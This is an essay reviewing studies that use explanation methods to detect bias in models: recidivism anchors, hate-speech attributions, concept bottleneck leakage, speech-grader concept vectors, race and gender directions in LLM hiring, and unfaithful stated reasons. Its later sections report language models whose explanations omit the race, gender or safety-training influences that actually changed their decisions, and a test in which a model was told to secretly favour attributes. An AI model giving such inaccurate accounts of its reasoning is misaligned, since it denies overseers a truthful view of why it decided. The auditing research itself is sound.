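Ribeiro and colleagues trained boosted trees on records of people released from prison in North Carolina in 1978 and 1980. One anchor predicted rearrest for anyone who was "male, black, 1 to 5 priors, not married, and crime not against property". They concluded that the model would be unfair if used for bail decisions, because race and gender feature prominently in its anchors.

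Given how the sampler works, the condition on race is decent evidence that the model reads the race column. It doesn't show that a white man with the same record would get a different prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues could have tested this by changing "black" to "white" in the altered copies, but they report no such test, and nothing else in the paper confirms the finding.

Another anchor for the same model predicts no rearrest for people with no priors and no prison violations whose crime was not against property. It includes neither race nor sex, so for most people in that group neither attribute changes the prediction. Race may therefore influence predictions mainly for people with some criminal record. Two rules are weak evidence for this, since the average anchor for this model covers very few cases.

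"Unfair" is a reasonable warning about a model that uses race to decide who stays in jail. But researchers trained this model for a study, using a balanced version of the data, so it may predict rearrest more or less often than a model for real bail decisions would. Race also had its own column, so a LIME chart could have shown that the model used it, and the finding doesn't show that rules expose bias that attributions miss.

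### Identity words in hate speech detection

Feature attribution should do best where single features already mean something to people. If a comment contains the word "Muslim", for example, an auditor can look directly at that word's score. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, tested 14 variants of attribution on four language models that classified comments as toxic or not. The comments mentioned groups defined by race, gender or religion, and the researchers left out any with slurs, since a slur is legitimate evidence of toxicity.

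They measured the unfairness of each prediction without using any explanation, by swapping the identity words:

$$\mathrm{IU}(x) = \Bigl|\, f(x) - \frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g' \ne g} f\bigl(x^{(g')}\bigr) \Bigr|.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the probability of the class that the model predicted, $G$ is the set of groups, $g$ is the group the comment mentions, and $x^{(g')}$ is the same comment with group $g'$ in its place. If the model gives a comment about Muslims an 80% probability of being toxic, and gives the versions about Christians and Jews 70% and 60%, the first comment's unfairness is 15 percentage points.

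The best attribution methods identified the unfair predictions well. One was Occlusion, which deletes a word and records how much the output changes. Others used the overall size of the gradient at a word, regardless of its sign. The table shows three ways of flagging 4,000 predictions about race by the language model Qwen3.

| Way of flagging a prediction | Flagged | Not flagged | Unfairness if flagged (points) | Unfairness if not flagged (points) |
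|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity word's gradient is in the top half | 2,000 | 2,000 | 5.02 | 0.09 |
| Model lists an identity word among its five reasons | 2,063 | 1,904 | 3.55 | 1.49 |
| Model admits that it relied on bias | 86 | 3,914 | 0.065 | 2.59 |

The half of the predictions with the largest gradients contained 98% of the unfairness. Predictions for which the model's output included an admission were fairer than the rest, so using admissions to find unfair predictions would be worse than choosing at random. The gradient flag is still only a rough guide to any single prediction, because its correlation with unfairness was 0.194.

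This is strong evidence for attributions because it rests on an independent measure, but the test favors them. Deleting "Muslim", as Occlusion does, is similar to replacing it with "Christian", so the two results should agree. An auditor with a list of identity words can also make the swaps directly, without using attributions. Neither approach would detect a model that penalizes a dialect, because no identity word is involved.

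Attributions failed when Wang and colleagues used them to choose the fairest model. The candidates were ordinary and debiased versions of the same models, ranked by the average size of the attribution scores for identity words on 200 or 500 comments. Measuring unfairness by swapping words in those comments was simpler and ranked the prompted models perfectly, and no attribution method consistently matched it. Attributions did worse than a random ranking at picking the fairest model. Wang and colleagues suspect that debiasing changes the attributions, which would make scores from different models incomparable.

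Neither attributions nor word swaps predicted differences in error rates between groups. One debiasing method trained the language model BERT on extra copies of comments with the identity words swapped. For race, this cut average unfairness from 3.17 to 0.50 points, but the gap between the two groups in missed toxic comments rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points.

Attributions were more useful during training. Wang and colleagues added a penalty for large attribution scores on identity words and chose its strength by weighing accuracy against fairness. This consistently reduced the gap in missed toxic comments for race, gender and religion, usually with little loss of accuracy. After this training, occlusion and most of the gradient-size methods could still find the remaining biased predictions, but scores based on attention weights became much less reliable. A model's owner can sometimes make its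 explanations look unbiased without making the model fair. Popoola and Sheppard consider this a structural risk for every method that explains a finished model.

### Gender that leaks through named concepts

Concept bottleneck models, which predict only from named concepts, are meant to be easier to inspect. An auditor can see how much weight the model gives a concept such as "necktie" and delete that concept. Tong, Salaun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification*, using 20,792 photographs of people doing 200 activities, such as frying or pedalling. GPT-3 supplied 1,976 candidate concepts, mostly objects and places. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, scored each photograph on the concepts.

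Bias amplification is how much a model strengthens the link between activity and gender. To measure it, researchers test how well a person's gender can be guessed from the model's predicted activities. They then repeat the test with the true activities, after adding enough random errors to make them only as accurate as the predictions. The difference between the two results is the bias amplification.

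| Model | Accuracy (%) | Bias amplification (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP with no further training | 30.74 | 7.12 |
| Ordinary classifier on CLIP's activations | 44.10 | 8.68 |
| Ordinary classifier, adversarial training | 42.83 | 7.21 |
| Concept bottleneck, few weights | 41.51 | 8.19 |
| Concept bottleneck, few weights, adversarial training | 40.06 | 6.87 |
| Concept bottleneck, top scores only | 43.35 | 7.84 |
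| Concept bottleneck, top scores only, adversarial training | 42.69 | 6.29 |

Making the model predict from named concepts alone lowered bias amplification only slightly, from 8.68 to 8.19. Tong and colleagues attribute the small size of the drop to leakage, meaning that the concept scores carry information unrelated to the concepts' names. When they trained the model to predict gender instead of activity, the concepts with the most weight for men included "a necktie" and "a surgeon", but also "clay" and "a mat". For women, they included "a nurse" and "a blouse", but also "a goal".

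Leakage is possible because each score is a number rather than a yes or no. Suppose 300 concept scores each differ between men and women by a tenth of a standard deviation and vary independently. One score predicts a person's gender correctly 52% of the time, barely better than guessing, but all 300 together predict it correctly 81% of the time. If an auditor deletes 50 of them, accuracy falls only to about 79%.

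Deleting concepts also achieved little. Tong and colleagues removed the 46 concepts that a language model rated as most biased and retrained the classifier, but fairness did not improve. They believe the new weights leaked gender information through the remaining concepts. They then kept the old weights and set the suspect concepts' scores to zero when the classifier made predictions. This lowered bias amplification by 0.3 points for those 46 concepts and by 0.5 points for the 50 that best predicted gender, but accuracy fell by about 0.6 points.

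Two other repairs worked better. One set all but each photograph's highest concept scores to zero. The other, adversarial training, penalised the model whenever a second network could predict gender from its output. Together they cut bias amplification by 28% compared with the ordinary classifier. Adversarial training without any concepts cut it by 17%. Much of the improvement therefore did not depend on naming concepts.

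The names can also mislead readers about a single prediction. For one photograph of frying, the top concepts were sensible ones such as "a stove" and "a kitchen", but 332 concepts contributed, and the 307 smallest contributions added up to about as much as the eight largest. When Tong and colleagues used only the top 25 concepts, the prediction changed to "cooking". A reader who checked the top concepts for gender would have found no mention of it and could have missed any gender information that leaked through the others.

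### Attributes that a model encodes but may not use

In *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) examined two automatic graders of spoken English tests. One processes a transcript with BERT, and the other also processes the audio with the speech model Whisper. For each attribute, they trained a CAV and compared its direction with the gradient of the predicted mark. Their measure is 1 minus the cosine similarity, so 1 means no sensitivity and lower values mean the attribute tends to raise the mark.

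In one layer of the Whisper grader, a linear classifier recognised the speaker's gender with 85% accuracy, but the sensitivity measure was 1.02, which means gender had almost no effect on the mark. In the BERT grader, the measure for native speakers of Dutch fell from 0.91 in one layer to 0.52 in the next, which looks like a growing bias in their favour. However, human examiners had also given Dutch speakers 0.82 points more than other speakers on a six-point scale, so the direction for Dutch speakers may partly represent good English.

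The size of the layers may explain the apparent growth. Two random directions in a layer of $d$ activations typically have a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, which is 0.04 for the first layer's 600 activations and 0.22 for the second layer's 20. The Dutch direction's similarity to the gradient was 0.09 in the first layer and 0.48 in the second, a little over twice the random level in both. A slight sensitivity against women in the second layer (1.11) looks like chance by the same calculation, especially since the classifier for gender was only 51.8% accurate there.

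An auditor would compare the grader's marks with the examiners' marks for the same people to find out whether it favours Dutch speakers. Labroo and colleagues report that Wei and colleagues (2021) did something similar for an older grader, and that the concepts they flagged corresponded to bias on speech that experts had scored. There is no such comparison for the two newer graders.

Disabling part of a network is another way to check whether that part contributes to a bias. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026) uses concept vectors to look for the parts of CLIP that link gender to 42 professions. Disabling four attention heads, small components that combine information from different parts of an image, lowered the association between gender and prediction from 0.381 to 0.362 on a scale from 0 to 1. Disabling random heads in the same layers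 did not have this effect. The four heads therefore contribute to the bias, but about 95% of the association remained without them. The results for age were weaker and less consistent.

### Race and gender directions in hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks (2025) make the clearest use of concept directions on language models in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They had models from 2024 and 2025 decide whether to interview job applicants, and changed the names on real résumés to signal race and gender. With simple prompts that warned against bias, interview rates barely differed between groups. When the prompts also described a real company or asked for only the top 10% of candidates, the rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

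Karvonen and Marks then looked for race and gender inside four open models. They took the difference between the average activations for two groups, using a separate set of artificial prompts, and scaled it to get a direction $u$ of length 1. During each hiring decision they replaced every activation vector $v$ with

$$v' = v - \bigl(\langle v,u\rangle - b\bigr)\,u,$$

where $\langle v,u\rangle$ is the vector's position along the direction and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. If one résumé is at 3 along the race direction, another is at 1 and the midpoint is 2, the edit moves both to 2 and leaves everything else alone.

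The edit reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every setting, and usually to below 1. This result is much better evidence than a TCAV score because it shows how decisions change when the concept is neutralised. The edit also worked on résumés that signalled race only through a college, such as Morehouse, where most students are Black. The researchers had built the direction from other signals, so the direction seems to represent race more generally.

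The direction may also include other things, since scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points after the edit, depending on the model. Karvonen and Marks discovered the bias through an ordinary experiment, changing names, before they computed any direction. Concept directions then helped them locate and reduce it.

### Bias that stated reasons leave out

Language models can also explain their decisions in words, the easiest kind of explanation to read. Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning in cases with a clear bias and found no mention of race or gender. For Claude 4 Sonnet, they examined the explanations for 63 résumés where changing the demographic signal had reversed the decision, and none acknowledged it.

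Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turned this comparison into a measurement. A second language model lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages or genders, and rewrites the question with one concept changed. The effect of a concept is the average change in the distribution of answers,

$$\mathrm{CE} = \frac{1}{|C'|}\sum_{c' \in C'} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(P(Y \mid x_{c \to c'}) \,\|\, P(Y \mid x)\bigr),$$

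where $C'$ contains the alternative values and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the answers do not change. Matton and colleagues correlate these effects with how often the model's explanations cite each concept. A high correlation means that the explanations mention what matters.

In the opening example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. With only the genders swapped, it preferred the older candidate, now a woman, 70% of the time. By the formula above, gender has an effect of about 0.42, yet the explanations never mentioned gender. They mentioned age in 62% of cases before the swap and 72% after it.

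On 30 questions designed to elicit stereotypes, the correlation was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.56 for GPT-4o. The intervals around these figures overlap heavily, so the ranking is uncertain. It would also be a poor guide for an auditor, because GPT-3.5 omitted social bias from its explanations more often than GPT-4o did. GPT-4o more often omitted the influence of its safety training, so an unstated influence is not always a prejudice. For example, when a question mentioned that one man was rich and another poor, GPT-4o declined to say who was incompetent and gave the ambiguity as its reason, but it frequently chose one of them when the details about wealth were removed.

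*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for concepts. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes attributes that might affect the decision. For each attribute, the method then makes two versions of many applications, one with the attribute and one without. It reports the attribute if the difference in acceptance rates is statistically significant and the model being tested cites the attribute in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

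Across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), every unstated gender bias the search found favoured women and every unstated racial bias favoured minorities. The hiring test used the same résumés as Karvonen and Marks and found biases in the same direction, though smaller, at 3 to 5 points. This supports their result but is not fully independent of it, because both studies changed names on the same documents. The search also found biases that nobody had listed in advance. Two models approved more loans when the application was in formal English, and one favoured job applicants who spoke Spanish although the job did not require it.

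To test their method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to secretly favour certain attributes, and the method detected 34 of 40 such biases. The findings on ordinary models are less certain, since a third of the reported effects have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. The rewritten applications may also differ in more than the intended attribute, even though a quality check removed 42% of the proposed concepts.

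A model that mentions race is not necessarily fairer. Grok 4.1 Fast referred to one race-related concept in 67.5% of its responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1, so the method reported few unstated biases for Grok. Some of Grok's decisions still changed with the applicant's race. In loan decisions, it sometimes mentioned an applicant's background and dismissed it as irrelevant. The only way to test that claim is to change the background and run the application again.
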